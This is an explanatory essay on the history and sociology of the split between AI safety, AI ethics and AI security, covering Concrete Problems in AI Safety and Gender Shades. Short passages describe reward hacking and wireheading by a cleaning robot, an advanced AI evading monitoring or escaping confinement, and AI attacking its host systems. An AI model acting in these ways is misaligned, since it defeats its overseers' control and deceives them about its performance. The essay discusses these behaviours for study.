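# How AI safety and AI ethics came to be treated as separate fields, and the dispute over the separation

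## The two fields and the sociology of disciplinary boundaries

AI safety, AI ethics and AI security are overlapping fields of research and practice that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Researchers in AI ethics study the harm AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Specialists in AI security protect AI systems from attackers and, in recent government usage, also protect the public and the state from AI-enabled threats. Since about 2011, researchers, funders, companies and governments have defined these fields partly by contrast with one another. They disagree about where the boundaries belong, and some see no good reason to separate safety from ethics.

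Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and the system misses a disease far more often in one group of patients than in the rest. An engineer who treats this as a safety problem looks for an unintended fault. Perhaps the developers trained the system on scans from other hospitals, and its accuracy fell when the patients changed. The engineer would test it on a wider range of patients and have it pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Someone who treats the failure as an ethics problem asks why the developers had so few scans from that group, whether patients had agreed to the use of their records, and how a patient can contest a missed diagnosis. A security specialist asks whether someone caused the error deliberately, since an attacker can produce the same pattern of mistakes by adding false examples to the training data. In that case the remedy is tighter control over the data, and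 much of the blame moves from the developer to the attacker.

Experts disagree about whether bias belongs to AI safety or AI ethics. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, count it under safety, since they use a biased medical system as their example of a system that is secure but unsafe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the vocabulary of papers from the two research communities and found that bias and fairness were characteristic subjects of AI ethics. This result depends partly on their sample, because they took their ethics papers from two conferences, one of which was the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

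### What members of the fields mean by the words

AI safety began with concern about machines that do not yet exist. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace its roots to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described advanced AI as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The field took shape in the mid-2010s around alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers or users intend. Some of its early money and recruits came from effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources. The field's characteristic subjects are technical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples include agents that try unsafe actions as they explore, groups of agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached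 an answer.

Most of these are accidents, meaning harms from an AI system that its designer did not intend. There is still disagreement over whether safety also includes misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which dozens of governments backed, covers malicious use, but Lin and colleagues would assign much of it to the field of security.

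AI ethics grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms. According to Bo and colleagues, it gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to do visible, documented damage. Its members call such damage "present harms", and they write about facial recognition, software that manages workers, and people who cannot appeal against an automated decision. Much of their work is sociotechnical, meaning that they study a technology together with the people, organisations and institutions around it, and they often involve the affected people in the research. Some of them also make what this report calls the distraction argument, that concern about future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms.

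Machine ethics is easily confused with AI ethics because of its name, but it has a different aim. Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral reasoning into a machine so that it makes good choices itself. Researchers in AI ethics usually focus on the people involved, such as the company that built a program that reads medical scans, the hospital that bought it, and the regulator that approved it. Even if machine ethics succeeded completely and produced a program that reasoned flawlessly about duties to patients, that would not settle who should answer when the program misses a tumour.

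Lin and colleagues define a security problem as one that involves something of value, a weakness in the system, and an adversary who means to exploit that weakness. They use an example from communications engineering to show why the adversary's intent matters for method. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from *m* by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and compares the two numbers, which will almost certainly differ if noise has garbled the message. But the checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Unlike noise, an adversary adapts to the defence, which is a good reason for different tools and perhaps for different specialists.

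The distinction is harder to apply in practice. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes, the event is both a security breach and a safety failure. Security specialists also use the term "security" more broadly than Lin and colleagues define it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. The agenda covers the protection of AI systems and the ways AI changes security elsewhere, for instance by helping criminals find flaws in ordinary software. It also includes the case of an AI system that attacks the computers it runs on. This attack has no human attacker, so it is unclear how a definition based on intent would classify it unless one ascribes intent to the system. The agenda also lists shared terminology as a priority.

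Biologists use similar terms to divide similar concerns. Biosafety means preventing the accidental release of dangerous organisms, biosecurity means preventing their deliberate misuse, and bioethics is the study of how people ought to practice biology and medicine.

### Boundary-work, jurisdiction and boundary objects

Sociologists were studying disputes over disciplinary boundaries long before one arose between AI safety and AI ethics. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers had looked for the feature that distinguishes science from everything else, without agreeing on one. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn noticed that people drew the line every day anyway. Editors rejected manuscripts as unscientific, and the National Science Foundation funded physicists but not psychics. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) instead examined how scientists draw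 the line and what they gain by it. He used the term "boundary-work" for the way they attribute selected characteristics to science (to its methods, practitioners and values) to mark off other intellectual activities as non-science.

Gieryn's fullest case is John Tyndall, who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in London in the decades after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Tyndall wanted money, posts and a place in the curriculum for science, and two groups stood in the way. The first was the churches, which had great influence over education and public opinion. When cattle plague struck in 1865 and cholera in 1866, the authorities called for public prayers. Tyndall supported a proposal to test whether such prayers worked by having the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious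 debate. When he argued against the clergy, Tyndall described science as useful, empirical, sceptical and free of emotion.

The engineers were a different obstacle, because many Britons believed that self-taught practical men had given the country its steam engines and telegraphs with little help from scientists. If that was true, there was no reason to pay for more science. Tyndall responded by describing science as theoretical, a search for unseen causes behind the facts, which people pursue for its own sake and which needs no more practical justification than Homer's *Iliad*. This description is hard to reconcile with his first, but it was useful against this opponent. Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists could pay for research out of the profits it brought them. Presenting science as valuable culture gave it a claim to Treasury money that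 profitability alone did not.

Tyndall's campaign illustrates the first of three uses that Gieryn finds for boundary-work, which is expansion into territory that another profession claims. The second is the expulsion of rivals from within. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists persuaded the city's learned institutions that phrenologists, who read character from the bumps on a skull, were not scientists. George Combe, the leading phrenologist there, could not get a university chair or form a phrenological section in the British Association. The third use is the protection of autonomy. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether open publication was helping the Soviet military. It separated basic university research from technology, attributed leaks mainly to equipment sales and espionage, and concluded that basic research should stay free of controls.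 But when the panel wanted to defend research budgets, it stressed how much technology depends on basic research.

All three cases concern science and its outsiders, whereas AI safety and AI ethics are both bodies of research. But Gieryn expected the same style of argument between disciplines and specialties, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find it in AI, where people dispute who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status and which problems deserve funding. Like Tyndall, advocates of AI safety have also emphasised different features of their field depending on what they contrasted it with. In 2011 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presented AI safety as an engineering discipline that should replace machine ethics. Five years later, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined AI safety around accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field.

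In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott describes professions as competitors for jurisdiction, a recognised claim to deal with a kind of problem. Clergy once had jurisdiction over much personal distress, but psychotherapists took a good part of it. Lawyers and accountants, by contrast, reached an agreement. Abstract knowledge lets a profession expand, because its members can use it to redescribe an unfamiliar problem as one of their own. New technology often creates such problems. On this account, no profession yet has jurisdiction over the hospital's scan reader, and "robustness failure", "discrimination" and "compromised system" are three attempts to claim it. A reviewer of the book notes that Abbott's theory can help predict where professions will fight, but not which will win.

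Groups can also work together without settling such claims. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum at Berkeley whose first director, Joseph Grinnell, depended on amateur collectors, university administrators, a wealthy patron and hired hands. They wanted different things from the museum and never reached a common view of it. They cooperated through boundary objects, such as a species of bird or the terrain of California, which each group understood in its own way but which kept a common identity across groups. Grinnell's strict rules for collecting and labelling also helped them cooperate. Flexible meaning alone does not make something a boundary object, and Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, complains that people often use the term as if it did. The object must also serve the groups' working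 arrangements, and the groups must move back and forth between its loose common form and the precise form each gives it. A standard form for reporting AI failures, which engineers and discrimination lawyers both filled in and used, would therefore be a better candidate than the phrase "AI safety", which people use in many senses.

None of this shows whether a particular boundary is a good one. Gieryn says Tyndall was "not disingenuous", because science really is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall chose among true descriptions. In Edinburgh, the anatomists had a motive to keep phrenology out, since they stood to lose authority if it won, but their side also had evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, governs sexual activity and is larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology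 was only an "estimative" science. Excluding phrenology served the anatomists and was largely right, although physiological psychologists later took up some of the phrenologists' ideas while Combe remained outside.

If people stand to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it does not settle whether the claim is true. Peer reviewers already work this way. Three of the people behind *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that several of their recommendations could enlarge its market. RAND, the research organisation that ran the review, gave the reviewers this disclosure and asked them whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Arguments for keeping AI safety and AI ethics separate should be checked in the same way, and so should arguments for abolishing the boundary, because the people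 who make them also have careers and budgets to protect. The sociology of professions does not answer the factual questions of whether the two fields' problems need different methods and whether important problems go unstudied because they span both fields.

### Chronology, 2011 to 2026

- **2011:** Yampolskiy calls for a science of AI "safety engineering" in place of machine ethics.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the existential risk from advanced AI.
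- **2016:** Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- **2018:** FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society hold their first meetings.
- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Prominent AI ethics researchers reply with the distraction argument.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and sets up an AI Safety Institute.
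- **January 2025:** The *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use among the risks it covers.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States also drops "safety" from the name of its own.
- **December 2025:** Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, argue that the safety and ethics communities should share research programmes and venues.
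- **July 2026:** Gekker and colleagues publish their agenda for AI security.

Four positions on the boundaries emerged in these years. Some researchers define safety as the prevention of accidents and leave fairness, privacy and deliberate attack to other fields. Many in AI ethics define their own field by accountability for harm that AI is already doing. Security specialists, and more recently governments, treat defence against deliberate harm as central. A fourth group holds that safety and ethics are one subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the idea that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition, but that in practice the field often treats research that fits it as marginal, or as not safety research at all.

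## Safety defined as the prevention of accidents

Researchers who define AI safety as the prevention of accidents start from harm that nobody wants. If a cleaning robot pushes a wet mop into an electrical socket, people can see that something went wrong without settling a moral dispute. The designers know how they want the robot to behave but lack a reliable method for building one that does, and designers of cars, factory machines and medical software have the same problem. On this view, finding that method is a technical problem general enough to need its own specialists, and skill in analysing discrimination or privacy law does not equip anyone to solve it.

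### Engineering in place of machine ethics

Yampolskiy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (2011) argued that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions, or to give them rights, were misguided. It proposed a science of safety engineering instead, and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. A *Q&A* (2024) published by his employer, the University of Louisville, credits him with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication.

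Yampolskiy expanded the argument in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, written with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000. They complained that machine ethics had grown for a decade without real progress. They said most work in the field was only debate over which school of human ethics to put into a machine, whether Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish. They did not expect the debate to end, because ethical norms differ between people and societies and no single code would satisfy humanity as a whole.

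Yampolskiy and Fox also thought machine ethicists were wrong to focus on machines of roughly human ability or less. Laws and punishments restrain people because nobody is much stronger than everyone else combined. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live alongside far more capable robots as long as the robots respected property rights. They replied that a machine would have no reason to respect those rights if it could evade monitoring and needed nothing humans could offer in trade. Teaching the machine what people consider right would not be enough either, because a program might pass a "Moral Turing Test" by predicting how humans answer moral questions and still have no motive to act on the answers.

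One of their more modest proposals was to confine an advanced AI and ask it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist who had devised two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years to test, could ask the AI which to try first. A wrong answer would waste three years, but since a human devised both cures, neither could be a trick by the AI to escape, and an answer of one bit per cure would leave little room for hidden messages. Their "grand challenge" was much harder, and far from anything an engineer could build, although they called their programme engineering. They wanted safe goals that would survive thousands of generations of self-redesign, ideally with each generation supplying a proof of its own safety. They admitted that such proofs might be impossible because of Löb's theorem, which limits what a consistent formal system can prove about its own soundness.

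They advised designers to avoid the question of robot rights by building tools that cannot suffer and do not want freedom. They also wanted review boards, like those for medical experiments, to identify and restrict projects that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with the flexibility of a human mind). Yampolskiy (2013) repeated the proposal in *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* and suggested an exception for research on safety measures.

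This is expansion in Gieryn's terms. Like Tyndall facing the clergy, Yampolskiy contrasted science with a rival body of thought, which he called "purely philosophical", and claimed its subject for engineers. The review boards conflict with Gieryn's third use, the protection of autonomy, because they would have put AI research under outside control, although the exception would have protected safety research.

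The break with ethics was less complete than the subtitle suggests. Yampolskiy and Fox rejected a universal moral code because people disagree about values, but they based their own science on "maximizing for what humans value", so engineers would still have to resolve that disagreement. They expected safety engineers to know the latest work in machine ethics, and ended by calling for journals and conferences on the ethics of future AI. Their criticism was also aimed specifically at machine ethics and did not address discrimination and privacy, the later concerns of AI ethics.

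The same worry could also be classed as ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and where Yampolskiy had been a visiting fellow. They imagined a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent moral principles someone gives it, throughout the universe and forever. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one pleasant experience. They then applied the same reasoning to machines. A machine designed to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one designed to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than satisfying the desires they already have.

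Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that people could avoid such results by describing their values more carefully. In one experiment they cite, researchers showed men pairs of photographs and asked which woman was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers then used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, and asked him why he had chosen it. Most of the men did not notice the switch and defended a preference they had never expressed. One man said "I like her smile", although the woman he had first picked looked solemn. If people know their own wishes this poorly, a programmer cannot learn them just by asking. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore recommended that a machine pursue what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and they asked philosophers, neuroscientists and economists to work out how.

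This text fits none of Gieryn's three uses. Muehlhauser and Helm tried to redirect machine ethics from within and did not question whether philosophers belonged in it. They shared Yampolskiy's fears and many of his arguments, so the subject cannot explain why he broke with ethics and they did not. Part of the difference was whom each wanted to recruit.

### The cleaning robot

From 2012 the success of deep neural networks gave researchers real systems to experiment on, and in 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject wide attention. These two developments made a more practical agenda possible. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the growth of empirical work on existential risk from AI to the period that followed. The best-known agenda of that period came from employees of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, with collaborators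 at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function, take too little care over the learning process, or make other mistakes in implementation. An objective function is the formula that scores how well a system is doing. They classified accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong, and gave each class an example from the life of an office-cleaning robot:

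- **Negative side effects:** The robot earns points only for moving a box across the room, so it knocks over a vase that stands in the way.
- **Reward hacking:** The robot earns points when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision or covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owner cannot rule on every object it finds.
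- **Safe exploration:** The robot learns by trying new mopping strategies, one of which involves the electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** The robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

The missing instruction about the vase is hard to write. A designer can subtract points for breaking vases, but the room also contains sockets, walls and furniture, and no list will cover everything. A more general remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. This gives the robot a reason to spare the vase, but also to stop people from moving anything. A better penalty compares the room with the state it would have reached under a "null policy", in which the robot does nothing, so that only the robot's effects count. But doing nothing can cause harm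 if the robot is holding a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance, since a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing.

Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's influence. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the most information an agent's actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings. It gives strange results when used for this purpose. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent whose every action a bystander writes down has maximum empowerment, even if it affects nothing else.

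A theory of justice would not fix these formulas, which are the best evidence that the field needs technical specialists. But Amodei and colleagues point out that side effects matter only because they may harm others. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it, so an ideal robot would understand the interests of all the people around it. When those interests conflict, someone has to decide whose should prevail, because better measurement cannot settle that question.

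### Two boundaries in one paper

Amodei and colleagues treated accidents as a separate class of problem from privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but wrote that they "strongly support" work on those topics too. In section 8, on related efforts, they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as "related problems" and posed a question for each. For fairness, they asked how to make sure that machine learning systems do not discriminate. They called research on these problems urgent and expected it to overlap usefully with their own.

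They did not explain why fairness falls outside the study of accidents, and their definition covers much of it. Discrimination by a machine is often harmful and unintended, and they name "insufficient or poorly curated training data" among the sources of accidents. Amodei himself soon used such a case in a podcast conversation with the risk researcher Seth Baum, published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*. Among the examples he gave of what had drawn him to safety was Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Amodei attributed the error to distributional shift. He said the training photographs had mostly shown white people, and the program should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and been cautious about its label.

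The two fields can study the same failure with much the same tools and still disagree about when they have fixed it, as an experiment proposed in *Concrete Problems* shows. Speech recognisers make more mistakes with accented or noisy speech, and they are usually overconfident about those mistakes. Amodei and colleagues suggested training one on a standard dataset so that its results on other speech would be "well-calibrated", even if not necessarily good. A well-calibrated system's confidence matches how often it is right. A recogniser could therefore misunderstand most speakers with a strong accent and still succeed, as long as it reported low confidence. That would improve safety, because a hospital or a car can respond to a warning but not to a silent error. But the product would still work worse for those speakers than for others, which is what a fairness researcher would measure.

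Amodei and colleagues separated their work more firmly from speculation about superintelligence. Section 8 of their paper describes a "futurist community" that includes Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work as more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning, and contrasted it with their own empirical study of practical problems. They also warned that extreme scenarios can lead to needlessly speculative discussion. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

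Amodei and colleagues nevertheless drew much of the content of *Concrete Problems* from the people they were distinguishing themselves from. They acknowledged that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already studied some of the issues they raised, such as "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. An early safety grant also paid for part of Paul Christiano's work on the paper. Roytburg and Miller describe *Concrete Problems* as the text that turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda.

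"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fits two of the uses Gieryn identified for boundary-work, expulsion and expansion. It resembles the expulsion of rivals because it opposed experiment to the futurists' speculation, much as the Edinburgh anatomists did when they shut out phrenology. The expulsion was mild, since Amodei and colleagues kept many of the futurists' problems, and Amodei told Baum he was glad that someone was thinking about extreme scenarios. The paper was also an expansion, because it presented safety as part of machine learning. Its separation of safety from ethics looks more like the settlement between Abbott's lawyers and accountants, in which each profession kept to its own work, except that only the safety side had drawn it up. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later objected that accidents cannot be understood apart from the organisations around a system.

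### The reasons for a technical field

In 2016 many AI researchers did not want to discuss long-term risk. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn watched a series of White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. But when they described their own research, they raised control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems.

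Amodei responded by choosing problems that researchers could test. He valued what he called the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects that a system has a certain fault, runs a test, finds only part of the fault, and tries again. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman acknowledged that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research was possible yet, but noted that some of the problems were already part of OpenAI Gym, a set of environments for testing learning agents.

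Testable problems also made the subject acceptable. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, told a journalist that the researchers were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought doubters like Etzioni had objected mostly to vagueness, because they could not see how anyone would write a paper about the risk. He was recalling the reception as a participant, two months after publication, and approval does not show that the field's boundaries were right. The reception still mattered, because machine learning researchers were best placed to repair machine learning systems and were unlikely to join a field they considered science fiction.

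Another reason was that the work would be useful whatever one believed about the future. Amodei argued that Bostrom's scenarios are roughly what follows when the same faults occur in a system more powerful than people. On this view, a researcher who prevented reward hacking in a cleaning robot would also be helping to make superintelligence safe. That holds only if a remedy that works on a weak system also works on a strong one. Yampolskiy and Fox had given a reason to doubt this, since a sufficiently capable machine may get around a constraint that worked on earlier ones. Amodei and colleagues could not test this in 2016 because no such machine existed.

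The better argument for specialists is that the same kinds of accident occur in very different machines. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, and a method learned on one might work on the other. Amodei and colleagues expected that fixing problems case by case would become inadequate as systems grew more autonomous. They also warned that even small accidents could make the public lose trust in automated systems, and that this loss would be justified. Safety researchers can specialise in this way without ignoring ethics. Amodei said he was interested in fairness and in the economic effects of AI, and he defended specialisation by saying that not everyone can work on everything. He was content for many researchers simply to build better speech systems, provided that enough others studied the social consequences.

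### How "safety" and "alignment" changed places

For a few years after 2016, "safety" was a more respectable word than "alignment" because it covered crashes by self-driving cars as well as the end of humanity. "Alignment" was used mostly by people who worried about the latter. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, traces the word to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote of "the value alignment problem". Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Christiano used it in 2016, when he also discussed the choice between the three terms in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*. By July 2018, alignment had its own newsletter and online forum.

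Supporters of the term "alignment" gave two reasons for preferring it to "safety", with opposite implications for whether the field should be separate. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry on a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed, objects that "safety" makes good behaviour sound like an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges up, because staying up is part of a bridge's purpose. This argument counts against any separate field of AI safety. Some participants on LessWrong gave a narrower reason, that "safety" had come to include other ethical and security concerns and that people working on existential risk needed their own word. This resembles what Gieryn calls expulsion, except that it removed topics from the field rather than people.

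The word "alignment" then changed meaning as language models became commercial products. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate "apple" into French if a user first typed a few other fruits with their translations, but it did not reliably follow instructions. David Krueger, a researcher on existential risk, recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that alignment techniques turned such models into products that anyone could use. Problems that most AI researchers had dismissed soon became central to their work, and many came to use "alignment" for getting a language model to do what its developers want. Some researchers now say that they work on alignment and distance themselves from "safety", although a few years earlier "safety" had seemed the less risky term to use.

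Achieving alignment in this sense would not by itself make a system safe. Krueger points out that an aligned system may still fail because it lacks the ability to do a task, and that developers may be unable to tell whether they have aligned it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) borrows a distinction from older branches of engineering between requirements, which describe what developers intend a system to do, and safety, which concerns the harm it does. A system can meet its requirements and still do harm, so developers who treat the two as the same can declare a product safe because it works as they planned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that even well-aligned systems do not necessarily keep a society safe, and cites an argument that alignment methods can also be used for censorship and manipulation. Yampolskiy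 had hoped to leave the disagreement about values to the philosophers, but it arises again here over whose intentions a system should follow.

AI safety research has spread well beyond accidents. According to Bo and colleagues, critics complained that safety researchers concentrated on the technology and neglected its complex effects on society, and the field responded by adding technical work on governance and system safety, the older engineering study of how whole systems fail. *Whose Safety?* (2026) also measures a shift in the technical papers. Between 2020 and 2025, agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents and the nearest successor to Yampolskiy's grand challenge, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. Work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18%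 to 60%. Some yearly samples contain fewer than 50 papers, so the exact shares are unstable, but the direction is clear. The paper links the shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers systems to attack and a reason to defend them. Defence against deliberate attack, which Amodei and colleagues had left to a neighbouring field in 2016, is now ordinary safety research.

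## Ethics defined as accountability for harm already being done

Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary robot to illustrate AI accidents, while researchers in AI ethics usually start with a product that people already use. They don't need to estimate how likely a harm is when it has already happened. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested because Facebook's software had mistranslated his post from "good morning" in Arabic to "attack them" in Hebrew.

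People who regard AI ethics as a separate field point out that harms like this are on record and fall mostly on people with little say over the technology. They can also identify who is responsible, since Facebook built the translator and the police chose to rely on it. A more accurate translator might prevent the next such arrest, but it would not settle what anyone owes the man or where he can complain. Those questions require knowledge of law, institutions and the history of discrimination, which engineers do not usually learn. The argument for safety specialists has the same form, with the roles reversed. *Whose Safety?* traces the growth of AI ethics to studies of systems in use, including one of a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients.

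### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at MIT, noticed that some face-detection programs worked less well on Black people than on white people. Timnit Gebru, a computer vision researcher at Stanford, began advising her on how to publish her results. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how Gebru had come to the subject. For her doctorate she had used software to identify 22 million cars in Google Street View photographs and compared the results with census and crime figures. Then in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly predicted it more often for Black people than for white people. The company that made COMPAS disputed the analysis, but Gebru began to wonder whether biased policing had affected the crime figures in her own research.

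In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets were of little use for comparing groups. One, which a US government agency had released and meant to be geographically diverse, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colour. They sorted people by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ from country to country and each covers many shades. A dermatologist assigned every face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale,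 which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker.

In April and May 2017 the programs misclassified these shares of each group:

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
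| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

These programs were 88% to 94% accurate overall, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the faces, accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the mistakes. Comparing results by skin type alone would have obscured much of this disparity, since Face++ made almost no mistakes with darker-skinned men.

Differences in photograph quality cannot explain the whole gap. The European portraits were generally sharper and more uniform than the African ones, but the South African portraits, which showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people, were of comparable resolution. On these, Microsoft's program made no mistakes with men or with lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The cause might still be something other than skin colour itself. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face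 shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but none of the companies had described that data.

*Gender Shades* is better evidence of unequal performance than of harm. Buolamwini and Gebru did not study people hurt by mistakes. They pointed instead to the police, whose face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans and who were more likely to run searches on African Americans. But guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying a suspect, and Buolamwini and Gebru called for more research on whether the performance gap persisted in other tasks.

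IBM's program also gave a confidence score with each answer. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned faces and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. The scores for darker-skinned women were too high, since the program misclassified a third of them. Corrected scores would have passed the calibration test that Amodei and colleagues proposed for speech recognisers, but they would not have satisfied Buolamwini and Gebru, who defined accountability as reporting performance for each group and "actively working to close performance gaps". They said accountability should also include consent and redress, which they did not study.

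### Machine ethics, company principles and the word "ethics"

This kind of research has little in common with machine ethics. Peter Asaro, a media scholar and co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, describes the difference in Public Seminar. The earliest work called AI ethics asked whether a computer could apply utilitarianism or might deserve rights. Self-driving cars later revived interest in the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to kill one person to save several. Asaro considers this renewed interest largely a distraction, although it did alert the public to the hard choices that programs would face.

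The researchers he prefers study decisions that organisations already hand to software. One of his examples is a program that suggests a new employee's salary based on past salaries. Employers have tended to pay women less than men, and women of colour less than white women, so the program may offer a woman of colour less than an equally qualified man, even if nobody intends it to.

Companies used the word "ethics" too. When Google negotiated to buy DeepMind, a British AI company, DeepMind's founders insisted on an internal ethics board. Google disclosed little about the board, but leaks indicated that Bostrom was a member. Asaro infers that the board dealt mainly with superintelligence, and doubts that it discussed the use of personal data for advertising, Google's main business.

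In 2018 Google published AI principles during an employee protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. The principles ruled out weapons but not all military work, and Google's chief executive would not say whether Maven complied with them. Within a few years, different organisations had published well over 100 such sets of principles. Asaro objects that the companies' principles bound nobody. He argues that they gave designers little guidance, that outsiders could not review how a company applied them, and that a company faced no penalty for violating them. He calls this "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to improve a company's image and avoid regulation. He applies the same phrase to longtermism, a focus on the far future, when it draws attention away from what companies are doing now. An audit like *Gender Shades* is harder to use in this way, because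 outsiders chose the test and named the companies when they published the results.

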